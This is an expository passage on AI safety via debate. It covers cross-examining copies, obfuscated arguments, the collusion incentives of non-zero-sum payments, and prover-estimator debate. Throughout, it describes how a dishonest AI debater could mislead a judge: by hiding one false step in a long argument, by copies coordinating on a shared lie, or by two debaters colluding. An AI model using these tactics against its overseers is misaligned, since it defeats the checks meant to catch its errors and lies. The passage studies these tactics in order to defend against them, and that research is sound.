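Now suppose the judge asks one copy about the first junction and another copy about the second. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so each copy's answer can depend only on the junction it was asked about. The copies' possible answers therefore define a colouring with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, though nobody has written it down. If no valid colouring exists, this one must give two joined junctions the same colour. The challenger names that pair, and the judge needs to read only two names and two colours.

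To find the pair, she must predict what the copies will say. The team assumes she can because the debaters are copies of each other. If the claimant's copies would answer unpredictably, she still knows how likely each answer is, and she can expose the inconsistency by repeating the question.

Complexity theorists already knew that a judge benefits from questioning parties separately. In a multi-prover interactive proof, a judge questions several powerful parties, called provers, who may agree on a story in advance but cannot communicate once questioning starts. As Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015) recount in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, such proofs can settle exactly the questions in NEXP, while a single prover can settle only those in PSPACE. Two provers and one round of questions are enough to settle any question in NEXP.

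Work on games between two rivals is closer to debate. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) studies games in which players cannot remember their earlier moves, a condition called imperfect recall. A debater who forgets everything between questions is in the same position as a series of fresh copies. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys the results for games that last many rounds.

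| What the players know | Questions a referee can settle |
| --- | --- |
| Both see the whole game | PSPACE |
| Both remember everything they have seen, but neither sees the whole game | EXP |
| The player arguing "yes" forgets, the other remembers | NEXP |
| The player arguing "no" forgets, the other remembers | coNEXP |

EXP contains the questions a computer can answer in exponential time, and coNEXP contains those whose "no" answers have exponentially long proofs. Researchers widely believe that PSPACE is smaller than EXP and that EXP is smaller than NEXP. A forgetful player helps the referee because a player who remembers can adjust each answer to fit the last.

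These results describe what the best possible players would do. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares several training proposals in this way, including debate with cross-examination, and assumes that training produces optimal play. A reader objected that physical machines cannot solve problems outside P, so a safety argument about optimal players would not cover any machine that people could build. Another replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, just as a proof that a learning method eventually converges gives some reason to trust it.

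Optimal play may not exist in cross-examination. The OpenAI team compared it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies and teammates lose unless they make the same move. If a team settles on rock, its opponents can predict that and play paper. If the teammates each choose at random, they will often fail to match. So whatever a team does, either it or its opponents can do better by changing. A dishonest debater has the same difficulty, because its copies must agree with one another without the challenger being able to predict their answers.

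This doesn't contradict Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium. In the theorem, each player can choose a complete plan at random and then follow it. In the games that Feigenbaum surveys, players choose their plans before the first move, so even a player who forgets stays consistent. To do the same, copies of an AI system would need a shared random choice that the opposing copies could not see.

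### A protocol for debaters with limited time

In the NEXP result, both debaters have unlimited computing power. If an honest debater needed that much power to win, the result would be of little use for training real systems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that an honest debater be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. They call this doubly-efficient debate because the honest debater's work stays manageable and the judge does much less.

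They treat human judgement as a black box that the debaters and the judge can query but that nobody has a formula for. The classical proof that one prover can settle any problem in PSPACE does not work in that setting, but they show that competition between debaters can take its place.

If human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol needs only a single challenge, as in the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. But different people give different answers, so two correct runs of the same procedure can disagree, and the debaters need a way to settle on one.

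Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn. The procedure is to find the relevant studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of opinion, so the claimant has to estimate how likely a person is to see one. At each step, the 2023 protocol works as follows:

1. The claimant states a probability *p* that the next answer is "yes".
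2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point.
3. If the result is at most *p*, the procedure continues as if the answer were "yes". Otherwise it continues as if the answer were "no".
4. The challenger may abort, which ends the debate and sends this one step to the judge.
5. After an abort, the judge puts the disputed question to many people and compares the share of "yes" answers with *p*. If the difference is too large, the challenger wins. Otherwise, the claimant wins.

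If the challenger never aborts, the last answer decides the debate.

For example, the claimant says there is a 75% chance that a person will find a clear flaw in a certain study. The copies give 0.83 and 0.45, which add up to 1.28, and the debaters keep only the fractional part, 0.28. This is below 0.75, so the procedure drops the study. If the challenger believes only 40% of people would see a flaw, she aborts and the judge asks people whether they see one.

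If the claimant drew the random number alone, he could state the right probability at every step and still choose whichever outcomes suited him. Adding two numbers prevents this, because the sum is completely random as long as one number is random and the other doesn't depend on it. Using separate copies keeps the numbers independent, since neither copy sees the other's number.

In terms of a challenge mechanism, the stated probability is the report, aborting is the challenge, and the judge's survey is the test. The claimant makes no counter-claim. The challenger can abort only once, so she has a strong reason not to waste it on a true report.

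### What the Lipschitz constant costs

The judge's survey cannot detect very small errors, and a dishonest claimant could shade every probability slightly in the same direction. Whether this matters depends on how sensitive the final answer is to the individual judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a Lipschitz constant *K*. If the chance of a "yes" to each question changes by at most *δ*, the chance that the whole procedure ends in "yes" must change by less than

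*K* × *δ*.

Suppose a procedure picks one of 100 studies at random and a person judges whether it is sound. Changing each study's probability of a "yes" by one percentage point changes the final probability by at most one point, so *K* is about 1. Now suppose all 100 studies are judged, and the procedure returns "yes" only if every answer is "yes". If each study has a 99.9% chance of a "yes", the final probability is 90.5%. If each chance falls to 99.8%, the final probability falls to 81.9%. That drop is about 86 times as large as the drop for each study, so *K* must be at least 86.

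The protocol sets *d* = 150*K*, rounded up if necessary. After an abort, the judge takes

*r* = 192 × *d*² × ln 100

samples and rules for the challenger if the share of "yes" answers differs from *p* by at least 1/(4*d*). If *K* = 1, then *d* = 150 and

*r* = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The judge would need almost 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step, and would rule against the claimant for an error of 1/600 (0.17 percentage points). Since *r* grows with the square of *K*, the procedure in which all 100 studies must pass would need about 147 billion answers.

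Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work rather than for practical use. They also checked a version of the theorem, with different constants, in the proof checker Lean 4. A tighter calculation would reduce the number of answers needed, but it would still be too large. Keeping the judge's sampling error below 1/1200 with 98% confidence, as the proof does, still takes about 1.9 million answers under an ordinary normal approximation when *K* = 1. The number is this large mainly because the proof requires the judge to detect tiny errors.

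Even with all these samples, the theorem guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. The organisers can raise this figure by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict. The main achievement is that the number of human answers depends on *K*, not on the length of the computation. This advantage disappears once *K* reaches about the square root of the number of steps, so there is little benefit for long procedures in which one wrong judgement can change the result.

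The honest debaters also have to predict human opinion very accurately. When *K* = 1, the proof relies on an honest claimant stating each probability to within 1/1200, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do. They also assume that a person with enough time could check the whole written argument, and they leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong about some questions.

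### Agreement between copies is not corroboration

Economists also keep informants apart and compare their reports, as the judge did with the two engineers. Simultaneous Report mechanisms do this with the buyer and the seller. The seller reports before the buyer can influence her, just as a copy answers before the main debate can influence it. Chen and colleagues mention the everyday case of online marketplaces that check one worker's answers against another's, although the workers usually don't know each other.

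However, two workers may have different information and make different mistakes, whereas two copies have the same information. Suppose two independent experts are each right about a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. They agree 68% of the time, and when they do, they are right 94% of the time. Two copies that make the same mistakes always agree, so they are still right only 80% of the time when they agree. Their agreement shows that the debater has a settled answer, but it doesn't make that answer more likely to be true.

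Copies of one AI system can also settle on the same lie, as the engineers could. They can do so more easily than two people, because each copy can work out what the others will say without exchanging a message. If the judge rewards answers only for matching, it will reward any lie that every copy tells.

To catch a consistent lie, the judge has to compare the answers with something outside the debaters' control. In the network example, the rule determines which junctions are joined, and two joined junctions must have different colours. In the debate about primes, once the claimant has committed to a range, the judge can count the primes in it. Cross-examination keeps a lie from changing, but defeating the lie still takes a challenge and a test.

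An error that the debaters sincerely share is harder to catch. If training has given every copy the same false belief, the claimant's copies will answer consistently, and the challenger, which is usually a copy too, has no reason to object. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) also argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not limit what else the debaters convey to the judge.

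### Paying debaters who do not cooperate

In most interactive proofs, the provers either work as a team or compete in a zero-sum game. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) lets each prover pursue its own payment, so designing a proof system becomes a mechanism design problem. The aim is for a second prover to agree with the first when the first is right and contradict it when the first is wrong.

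One of their examples uses the colouring question again, this time for a network small enough for the claimant to write out the whole colouring. He either says that no valid colouring exists or submits one. The challenger may then accept it or name two joined points with the same colour, and the judge checks only those two points.

| What happens | Claimant | Challenger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimant says no colouring exists | $1 | $0 |
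| Claimant submits a colouring, challenger accepts | $2 | $1 |
| Challenger names a pair, and it does match | $0 | $2 |
| Challenger names a pair, but it does not match | $2 | $0 |

The challenger has no move in the first row, so the table gives her nothing there. She earns $2 for exposing a bad colouring but only $1 for accepting it. If the colouring is valid, she earns $1 for accepting it and nothing for disputing it. The claimant can foresee this, so he submits a colouring only if it is valid.

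The result doesn't depend on subgame perfection. In a Nash equilibrium, a challenger who actually receives a bad colouring must expose it, which leaves the claimant with $0 when he could have had $1. If a valid colouring exists, submitting it earns him $2 whatever she does. Every Nash equilibrium therefore gives the right answer. The sale needed subgame perfection because the judge there couldn't check anything, whereas here the judge can check two colours.

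Unlike in debate, the challenger in this game gets paid for agreeing with a true claim. In a zero-sum debate, she loses whenever the claimant is right, so she has an incentive to confuse the judge. Here she gives up a guaranteed $1 if she challenges, which acts like the cost of preparing a challenge in the repaired bridge game. As in that game, she exposes lies and accepts true claims as long as the judge's error rate is below 50%.

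However, the payments give the two parties a reason to collude. If no valid colouring exists, they earn $1 in total by being honest, but $3 if the claimant submits a bad colouring and the challenger accepts it. Two AI systems that are copies of each other, or that share a goal, might well prefer to collude. Zero-sum payments avoid this problem.

In more complicated protocols, provers don't see one another's messages, so their beliefs about earlier moves can matter. Such beliefs brought back the bad equilibrium in the sale. Chen and colleagues rule this out by requiring each prover's best reply, at any point the game should never reach, to be the same whatever that prover believes. This condition is demanding, but the designer chooses the game and can try to build one that meets it. The provers in Chen and colleagues' model know the right answer because they have unlimited computing power,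 so the result doesn't show what happens when provers have private doubts about it.

They also measure how much a prover loses by lying. If the loss is too small to matter, a lazy prover may give a default answer, and a training process could easily miss a tiny difference in reward. In the colouring game, a lie costs the claimant at least $1. In other protocols, the loss shrinks as the question gets longer. If it shrinks no faster than one over some polynomial in the question's length, non-cooperating provers can settle exactly the questions in P^NEXP, which are those an efficient computer could answer if it could consult a perfect solver for NEXP problems, choosing each query after seeing the previous answers.

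Provers who work as a team and share one total payment can settle only questions for which the computer could submit all its queries at once. If the queries came one after another, the team might give a wrong answer early on to get better-paid questions later. For the questions that remain, the 2015 protocols of Chen and colleagues get the right answer even from a team, because the team's total payment is highest only when the judge reaches that answer. A designer who suspects that the debaters are cooperating could therefore pay them as a team, though they could then settle a somewhat narrower range of questions.

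## Obfuscated arguments: when the challenger cannot find the flaw

The protocols described so far all need a challenger who can point to a specific error, such as a wrong count, a false step in a program or two joined junctions of the same colour. But a challenger can be certain that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often exploit this, even under the OpenAI team's improved rules. They called it the obfuscated argument problem and had no remedy for it.

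An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion with many steps, nearly all of them true. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know some step must be wrong, but neither knows which. The argument is too long for them to find the error by trying steps at random. Irving and others pointed out that debate might fail when the best move is too hard to compute. Years later, Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language can often create this situation on purpose, and that the result looks much like an honest argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats obfuscated arguments as the main reason a debate might reach a different verdict from a full examination of the argument.

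### A composite number whose factors nobody can find

In the usual example, *N* is the product of two different secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, but the claimant says that *N* is prime.

Both debaters can quickly establish that he is wrong. If *N* were prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by *N* would leave a remainder of 1. For 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so we know 15 is not prime without having to find its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller-Rabin test, a more reliable version of this idea, works quickly even on enormous numbers. Finding the factors is much harder. Nobody knows an efficient way to do it with ordinary computers, and RSA encryption depends on that.

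*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how the claimant can use this gap. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so the claimant only needs to cover the numbers from 2 to √*N*. He divides this range into *q* intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of *N*. Exactly one of the *q* claims is false, because the range contains only one factor, the smaller of the two primes. The challenger picks an interval to dispute, the claimant divides it into *q* smaller intervals, and so on.

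Suppose he draws the boundaries so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any interval. Then the challenger can only guess. After *d* rounds there are *q*^*d* possible final claims, one of which is false, so her chance of reaching it is

1/*q*^*d*.

With *q* = 10 and *d* = 6, that chance is one in a million. After a single wrong guess, the challenger can no longer reach the flaw, because everything below a true claim is also true.

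The challenger in the dispute over the million-step program would have faced similar odds if she had been guessing, but she had run the program herself and knew which half to dispute each time. For RSA-2048, a published number of this kind with 617 digits, narrowing the search to a single candidate would take about 300 rounds, so six rounds would barely begin it.

The judge learns almost nothing from checking the final claim. Suppose the judge thinks an argument with a million final claims is equally likely to be honest or obfuscated, and then finds that one randomly chosen claim is true. This would happen every time with an honest argument and 999,999 times in a million with an obfuscated one. The judge's confidence that the argument is honest should rise from 50% to 50.000025%.

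### Knowing that a report is false and knowing where

In the standard theory of challenge mechanisms, a party who knows the state also knows the winning challenge. The seller who knew that quality was high only had to dispute the announcement of "low". In Moore and Repullo's general version, the challenger names the true state. Here the challenger knows the state (*N* is composite) and knows that some sequence of choices would win, but she can't work out which one.

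This is a different problem from the small doubts that Aghion and colleagues studied. The seller in their example kept quiet because the buyer's report made her distrust her own signal. This challenger is sure that the report is false, but she lacks the computing time to factor *N*. More information about the state would not help her, because she already has *N*, which completely determines its factors. In most economic models, people know everything that follows from what they know, so she would know the factors too.

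The theory of evidence has the same gap. A factor would prove that *N* is composite, and no such proof could exist if *N* were prime. The evidence therefore differs between the two states, as Ben-Porath and Lipman's measurability condition requires. But their model describes what a party can prove, and a real debater can't use a proof that nobody can find in time.

### When a challenge is worth the search

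Suppose that searching for the false claim costs the challenger *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. She receives *W* if she finds it and loses *L* if she doesn't, while letting the report stand gives her 0. If the judge makes no mistakes, a challenge is worth making when

*pW* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, or *p* > (*L* + *c*)/(*W* + *L*).

When the challenger knows where the lie is, *p* is close to 1 and a modest reward is enough. If *p* is one in a million, the cost is 1, and failure carries no penalty, the reward must exceed a million. With a penalty of 10, it must exceed about 11 million.

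In a zero-sum debate, where the reward and the penalty are both equal to the stake *K*, the condition becomes

*p* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*K*).

Raising the stake shrinks only the last term. If her chance of finding the flaw is below one half, no stake is large enough to make the challenge worthwhile.

The designer could give up zero-sum payoffs and raise only the reward, but then the judge's mistakes become a problem. Suppose the judge rules wrongly on one final claim in a thousand. A challenger who disputes a true report wins 0.1% of the time, and one who guesses her way through the obfuscated argument wins about 0.1001% of the time. With a cost of 1 and no penalty, she leaves true reports alone only if the reward is below 1,000, and she disputes the obfuscated argument only if it is above about 999. The designer would have to know the judge's error rate almost exactly to set a reward in that range.

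She could also search harder. If checking each final claim takes effort *c*, then checking *k* of the million claims takes *kc* and finds the flaw with probability *k*/1,000,000. Without a penalty, this is worthwhile only if the reward exceeds 1,000,000*c*, the effort of checking every claim. A reward that justifies a small search must therefore be large enough to justify a complete one, and for a number like RSA-2048 a complete search is impossible whatever the reward.

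Larger fines do little to deter the claimant either. If the chance of being caught is one in a million, a fine of a million costs him 1 on average. A system in training would also incur that fine so rarely that it would probably never learn to avoid it.

Under the OpenAI team's existing rules, the debater who chose which claim to argue about next lost a small part of their score. The team added this penalty to stop a dishonest debater from forcing a draw by steering every debate into pointless questions. As Barnes explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can take the penalty several times and recover all the points by winning, while a dishonest one keeps losing points and never finds a mistake. Against an obfuscated argument, however, the honest debater also keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

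### Building a false argument from coin tosses

Barnes and Christiano also give a version of the trick in formal logic, so it does not depend on number theory. Suppose the claimant has to defend a false claim, *F*. He picks a statement *A* that is 50% likely to be true and claims both *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*. The second claim means "if *A*, then *F*" and is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. Since *F* is false, his first claim is false if *A* is false, and his second is false if *A* is true. Unless the challenger knows whether *A* is true, she doesn't know which claim to dispute.

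He can then defend each claim the same way, using two more statements, *B* and *C*, that are also 50% likely to be true. This gives him four claims, only one of which is false.

| The facts | The only false claim |
| --- | --- |
| *A* is false, *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| *A* is false, *B* is false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| *A* is true, *C* is true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| *A* is true, *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

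Each of the four claims is equally likely to be the false one if *A*, *B* and *C* are independent. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are more than a million claims. The claimant never needs to know whether *A*, *B* or *C* is true.

The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to support his answer if the judge grants it. After many repetitions, either he is defending something true or he has many false claims that he is allowed to assume.

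Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and trials with human debaters ran into the same difficulty. But Barnes told Filan that the team had judged many of these arguments by eye and had not firmly established that the method works. In a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), she thought it plausible that the method would fail for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The arithmetic above shows what happens if a claimant can build an obfuscated argument, but not how often he can.

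### Letting the challenger object without saying where

Letting the challenger win by saying that the argument has a flaw somewhere doesn't solve the problem. She would be right in the debate about *N*, but a dishonest challenger can say the same about a correct argument. The objection therefore isn't evidence of a flaw, and a judge who always accepts it will reject every long argument.

Suppose the honest debater is now the claimant. She says that *N* is composite, presents the result of a primality test, and proves that the test works. Her opponent replies that he is sure the proof contains an error but can't find it. In both debates, the judge sees a long argument that one side considers almost certainly sound and the other considers flawed. Every step the judge could check in the honest argument is correct, as is almost every step in the obfuscated one.

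The honest debater could probably win in this case. The proof for the primality test is fairly short, and a competent mathematician would expect to find any error in it. Failing to find an error is therefore good evidence that the proof is sound, while failing to find a factor of *N* is no evidence that *N* is prime. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the primality example to defeat debate, because the honest debater might be able to explain this difference to the judge.

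A reader of *Debate update* suggested, as a general remedy, that the debaters argue about whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but worried that the honest debater's reasons might come from experience. Someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that an approach is needlessly messy without being able to justify this to a layperson.

Honest arguments can also look suspicious. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each had around 30 claims when less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single claim. If an argument needs 60 such claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 55%.

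### Making the claimant prove that nothing is hidden

The opposite fix is to reject any argument that could be hiding a flaw. This makes debate sound, because obfuscated arguments no longer win, but incomplete, because true but intricate claims also lose. Barnes wrote in her 2025 comments that this is why she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge can still trust an argument if it is small enough that a search would find even a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. For example, if a conclusion fails only when at least 10% of a million final claims are false, 50 random checks will expose a false conclusion more than 99% of the time. But a mathematical proof or a program can fail because of a single error.

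The claimant could instead write out the whole argument for the challenger to search, as in the protocol for debaters with limited time, but the full argument can be very long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers AI systems that have learned shortcuts a person can't judge directly. Suppose an argument has a thousand shortcut steps, and each one expands into a thousand steps that a person can judge. Writing everything out takes a million steps. With recursive debate, the claimant writes the thousand shortcut steps and expands only the one that the challenger disputes, for a total of 2,000. But if neither debater knows which shortcut step is wrong, the challenger needs all thousand expanded, which again takes about a million steps.

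Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time work, people can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is like NP except that the judge may use random choices and accept a small chance of error. MA is much weaker than PSPACE and NEXP, the classes that debate could reach if the debaters had unlimited computing power. They also note that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to write out a step-by-step argument that would make a layperson equally confident.

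### Questioning copies that don't know either

Cross-examination catches a claimant who changes his answers to suit the objection, but in the debate about *N* he does not need to. If the challenger asks ten fresh copies whether the seventh interval contains a factor, all ten can answer no, and they will probably be right. Questioning the copies does not expose the flaw because they cannot locate it either.

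The NEXP result doesn't help her either, because it relies on the challenger finding two junctions to which the claimant's copies would give the same colour. Even if the answer about any one junction is easy to predict, finding the faulty pair among 2¹⁰⁰ junctions may be as hopeless as finding a factor of *N*.

The 2024 post explores a way to use copies to expose the claimant's ignorance instead. The challenger secretly picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the claimant which intervals contain a factor of the product. Because she knows the factors, she can prove it if the copy answers wrongly, which would show that the claimant's confident statements about intervals can't be trusted. The method works only if she can create questions whose answers only she knows, and the copy can't tell them from the questions that come up in the real debate.

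These requirements are not always met. A cryptographic hash function's output is easy to compute from an input, but finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible. If she can choose the output, she can pick an input, hash it, and ask which input gives the result. If the output is fixed in advance, she would have to find a matching input herself, which is infeasible.

A reader raised a simpler objection, that the copy could just answer "I don't know". One of the researchers replied that this would count against the claimant only if the planted questions were known to be about as hard as the real ones, and that the team didn't know how to state this condition in a useful form. Brown-Cohen and Irving's later protocol, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw.

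## Protocols that change what must be challenged

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. In this protocol, the challenger only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the claimant then has to show where those estimates are wrong.

They call the claimant the prover and the opponent the estimator, and they compare the estimator's job to reviewing code. Reviewers often can't point to a bug, but they can usually tell which parts of a program are likely to contain one and ask for tests there.

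### Odds instead of objections

Suppose the prover has written a program with ten modules and claims that it works. Both sides agree in advance how to combine the subclaims: the program works if every module does. The debate has *d* rounds, numbered down from *d* to 1, and then a check by the judge. The stakes multiply by ρ from each round to the next, where ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to small errors. Writing *r* for 1/ρ, the protocol works as follows:

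1. The prover answers the main question "yes" or "no".
2. The estimator states a probability *p* that the right answer is "yes". The organisers draw an answer with that probability and pay the prover *r*^(*d*+1) if it matches his.
3. The prover says that *p* is too low (*a* = 1), too high (*a* = −1) or about right (*a* = 0), and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
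5. The organisers draw a set of answers from these probabilities and combine them into a result *M*, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In round *k*, the prover receives *r*^*k* × *a* × (*M* − *p*) from the estimator, or pays her if the amount is negative.
6. The prover picks one subclaim. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new *p*, and the next round starts at step 3.
7. After the last round, the prover says whether the final *p* is too low or too high, and the judge answers the remaining subclaim. The same formula sets the last payment, with the judge's answer in place of *M* and a stake of 1.

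With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the payment in step 2 is at most 1/256, the rounds have stakes of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's check has a stake of 1.

The payments in step 5 depend on how the estimator's own probabilities compare. If she gives the main claim 80% but her probabilities for the modules imply 30%, a prover who said "too high" gains half the stake on average. Only the last payment depends on the facts. If the judge needs a piece of evidence to check them, the organisers get it from a copy of the prover that has seen none of the debate and so can't tailor the evidence to the dispute.

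The estimator's probabilities are the counter-claim, and the prover has to challenge them. This reverses the roles in the recursive debates described earlier.

| | Recursive debate | Prover-estimator debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements open to challenge | Claimant's subclaims | Estimator's probabilities |
| Who has to find an error | Challenger | Prover |
| What that party must name | A false subclaim | A wrong probability, and whether it is too high or too low |
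| If neither side can find an error | Claimant wins | Prover gains almost nothing |

### Why spreading doubt costs little

Suppose a trial run has crashed, and both sides now know that exactly one module has a bug. Neither knows which module, just as neither side in the debate about *N* knew which interval contained a factor. The prover still claims that the program works.

The estimator gives the main claim 0%. She gives each module a 90% chance of being sound and adds that exactly one is faulty. Any set of answers drawn from these probabilities contains one "no", so the combined result is always "no", which matches her 0%. The prover gains nothing from the comparison and has to dispute a module. If he says that 90% is too low, he gains 0.1 if the module is sound and loses 0.9 if it is faulty. On average, he gets

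0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" reverses the amounts and also gives 0. Splitting the module into ten functions doesn't help him, because she gives each function a 99% chance of being sound and the same calculation applies.

Her numbers do have to be consistent. If she gave every module 100%, the program would have to work, which contradicts her 0%. If she gave each module 90% and treated them as independent, the program would have a 35% chance of working, which contradicts it too. She therefore has to say how likely each combination of answers is, and ten modules have 1,024 combinations.

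A prover with no better information than hers gains nothing on average. If he knows more, he can gain, so her probabilities have to reflect whatever he could exploit, but she doesn't need to know the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this precise using computational indistinguishability. Averaged over the questions, the prover can't use his strategy to distinguish the true answers from answers drawn from her probabilities by more than a small margin.

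They prove that such probabilities exist by describing how to build them. The procedure starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely, finds a way the prover could tell these probabilities from the true answers, corrects for it, and repeats. The corrections use an optimisation method called online gradient descent, and a standard result about that method limits how many are needed. But nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of modest size exists, but a training process would still have to find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) stress this gap for debate in general in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*.

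### Stability and the honest prover

A dishonest estimator can spread doubt too. Suppose the program does work and has 100 modules. She gives the main claim, that the program works, a probability of 0%, gives each module a 99% chance of working, and says that exactly one is faulty. Her probabilities are consistent. She is completely wrong about the program but off by only one percentage point on each module, so the honest prover can catch her only by that small margin.

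He needs an argument in which a large error about the main claim forces a fairly large error about some subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. If no subclaim's probability is off by more than *e*, the probability that they imply for the main claim must be off by at most

ρ × *e*.

For the 100 modules, ρ is 100. The paper compares the requirement to the sensitivity analyses scientists run when they combine many studies, dropping one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

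The growing stakes make up for the errors that stability still allows. Let *e*ₖ be the estimator's error on the claim that starts round *k*, and *E* her error on the main question. An honest prover knows the true answers, so he always names the right direction, and he picks the subclaim with the largest error, *e*ₖ₋₁. Since *r*ρ = 1, the most she can gain in round *k* is

*r*^*k* × (ρ*e*ₖ₋₁ − *e*ₖ) = *r*^(*k*−1) × *e*ₖ₋₁ − *r*^*k* × *e*ₖ.

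When we add up the rounds, the intermediate terms cancel and leave *e*₀ − *r*^*d* × *E*. The judge's check then costs her *e*₀, and the draw in step 2 saves her *r*^(*d*+1) × *E*. Compared with honest estimates, her error therefore changes her total by at most

−(*r*^*d* − *r*^(*d*+1)) × *E*.

This is negative whenever *E* is above 0, so she does best by being honest. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, a complete lie about the main question leaves her worse off by at least 1/64 − 1/256, or about 0.012.

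The two main guarantees concern the prover's average reward. An honest prover gets at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1)

whatever the estimator does (completeness). A prover who answers a share *P* of the questions correctly gets at most

*P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η

against a suitable estimator (soundness), where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator does more work.

Completeness applies to questions for which the prover has a stable split and knows the answer to every subclaim. Soundness requires neither condition. An unstable argument may therefore cause an honest prover to lose the debate, but it doesn't help a dishonest one.

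The estimator's strategy is a circuit whose size is of the order of

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²

for questions of length *n*, and each gate may consult the prover's own strategy. The exponential term comes from listing every combination of answers. It is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten, and roughly 10⁸⁹ for 99, so this construction is feasible only for narrow splits.

The margin η also has to be very small. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, a prover who is right about 80% of the questions earns only about 0.0008 less than one who is always right. Setting η to 0.0001 makes that difference visible but multiplies the estimator's size by 100 million.

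### What the July 2026 version corrects

These bounds come from the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the main theorem. Under the earlier theorem, an honest prover would receive an average reward of about 1/*n*, even when the length of the full argument was some fixed power of *n*.

The problem was the probability that went forward with a disputed subclaim. Under the earlier rules, the organisers drew answers to the subclaims one at a time, and the estimator stated each probability based on the answers already drawn. If the prover then disputed the fifth subclaim, the estimator had to defend a probability that depended on the particular answers drawn for the first four.

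Suppose two subclaims are either both true or both false, and neither debater can tell which. A sensible estimator gives each a 50% chance and says that they will match. If the draw for one comes out "true", her probability for the other becomes 100%. But the draw reflects her estimates, not the facts, so the other subclaim is still only 50% likely to be true. The prover says 100% is too high and gains half the stake on average when the judge checks. If the draw comes out "false", he says 0% is too low and gains the same amount. He can do this without knowing whether the subclaims are true, and even when his main answer is wrong, so the soundness guarantee fails.

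The corrected proof uses the estimator's overall probability for the disputed subclaim, which is 50% here regardless of the draw, so the prover has nothing to exploit.

The correction makes the honest prover's task harder. The earlier stability condition covered only errors that stayed small whatever answers had come before, so it allowed for scattered mistakes but not for mistakes that occur together. When errors are judged by overall probabilities, an estimator can be wrong about many subclaims at once while its error on each looks small. The corrected condition must cover these linked errors, which makes ρ at least 1 for any argument whose subclaims matter, compared with 1/2 in the earlier theorem.

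The earlier version also offered a general method for making arguments stable by backing every human judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. Under the corrected condition, voting doesn't help an argument in which every step is necessary. Suppose an argument has ten steps with 99 opinions behind each. Only 50 wrong opinions out of 990 are needed to produce a false conclusion if they all concern the same step. This gives a ρ of 990/50, or about 20, compared with 10 if each step rests on a single opinion.

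### Checking a paper at random

In October 2026, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen described a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The claimant splits his claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The challenger then either shows that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the claimant loses immediately, or picks a subclaim for the next round. After *d* splits, the judge checks the remaining subclaim.

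In their example, an AI system has written a social science paper and says that one of the paper's statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this if most published papers on the subject are sound and support the assumption. Suppose there are 99 published papers on the subject and the system says that 66 of them meet both conditions.

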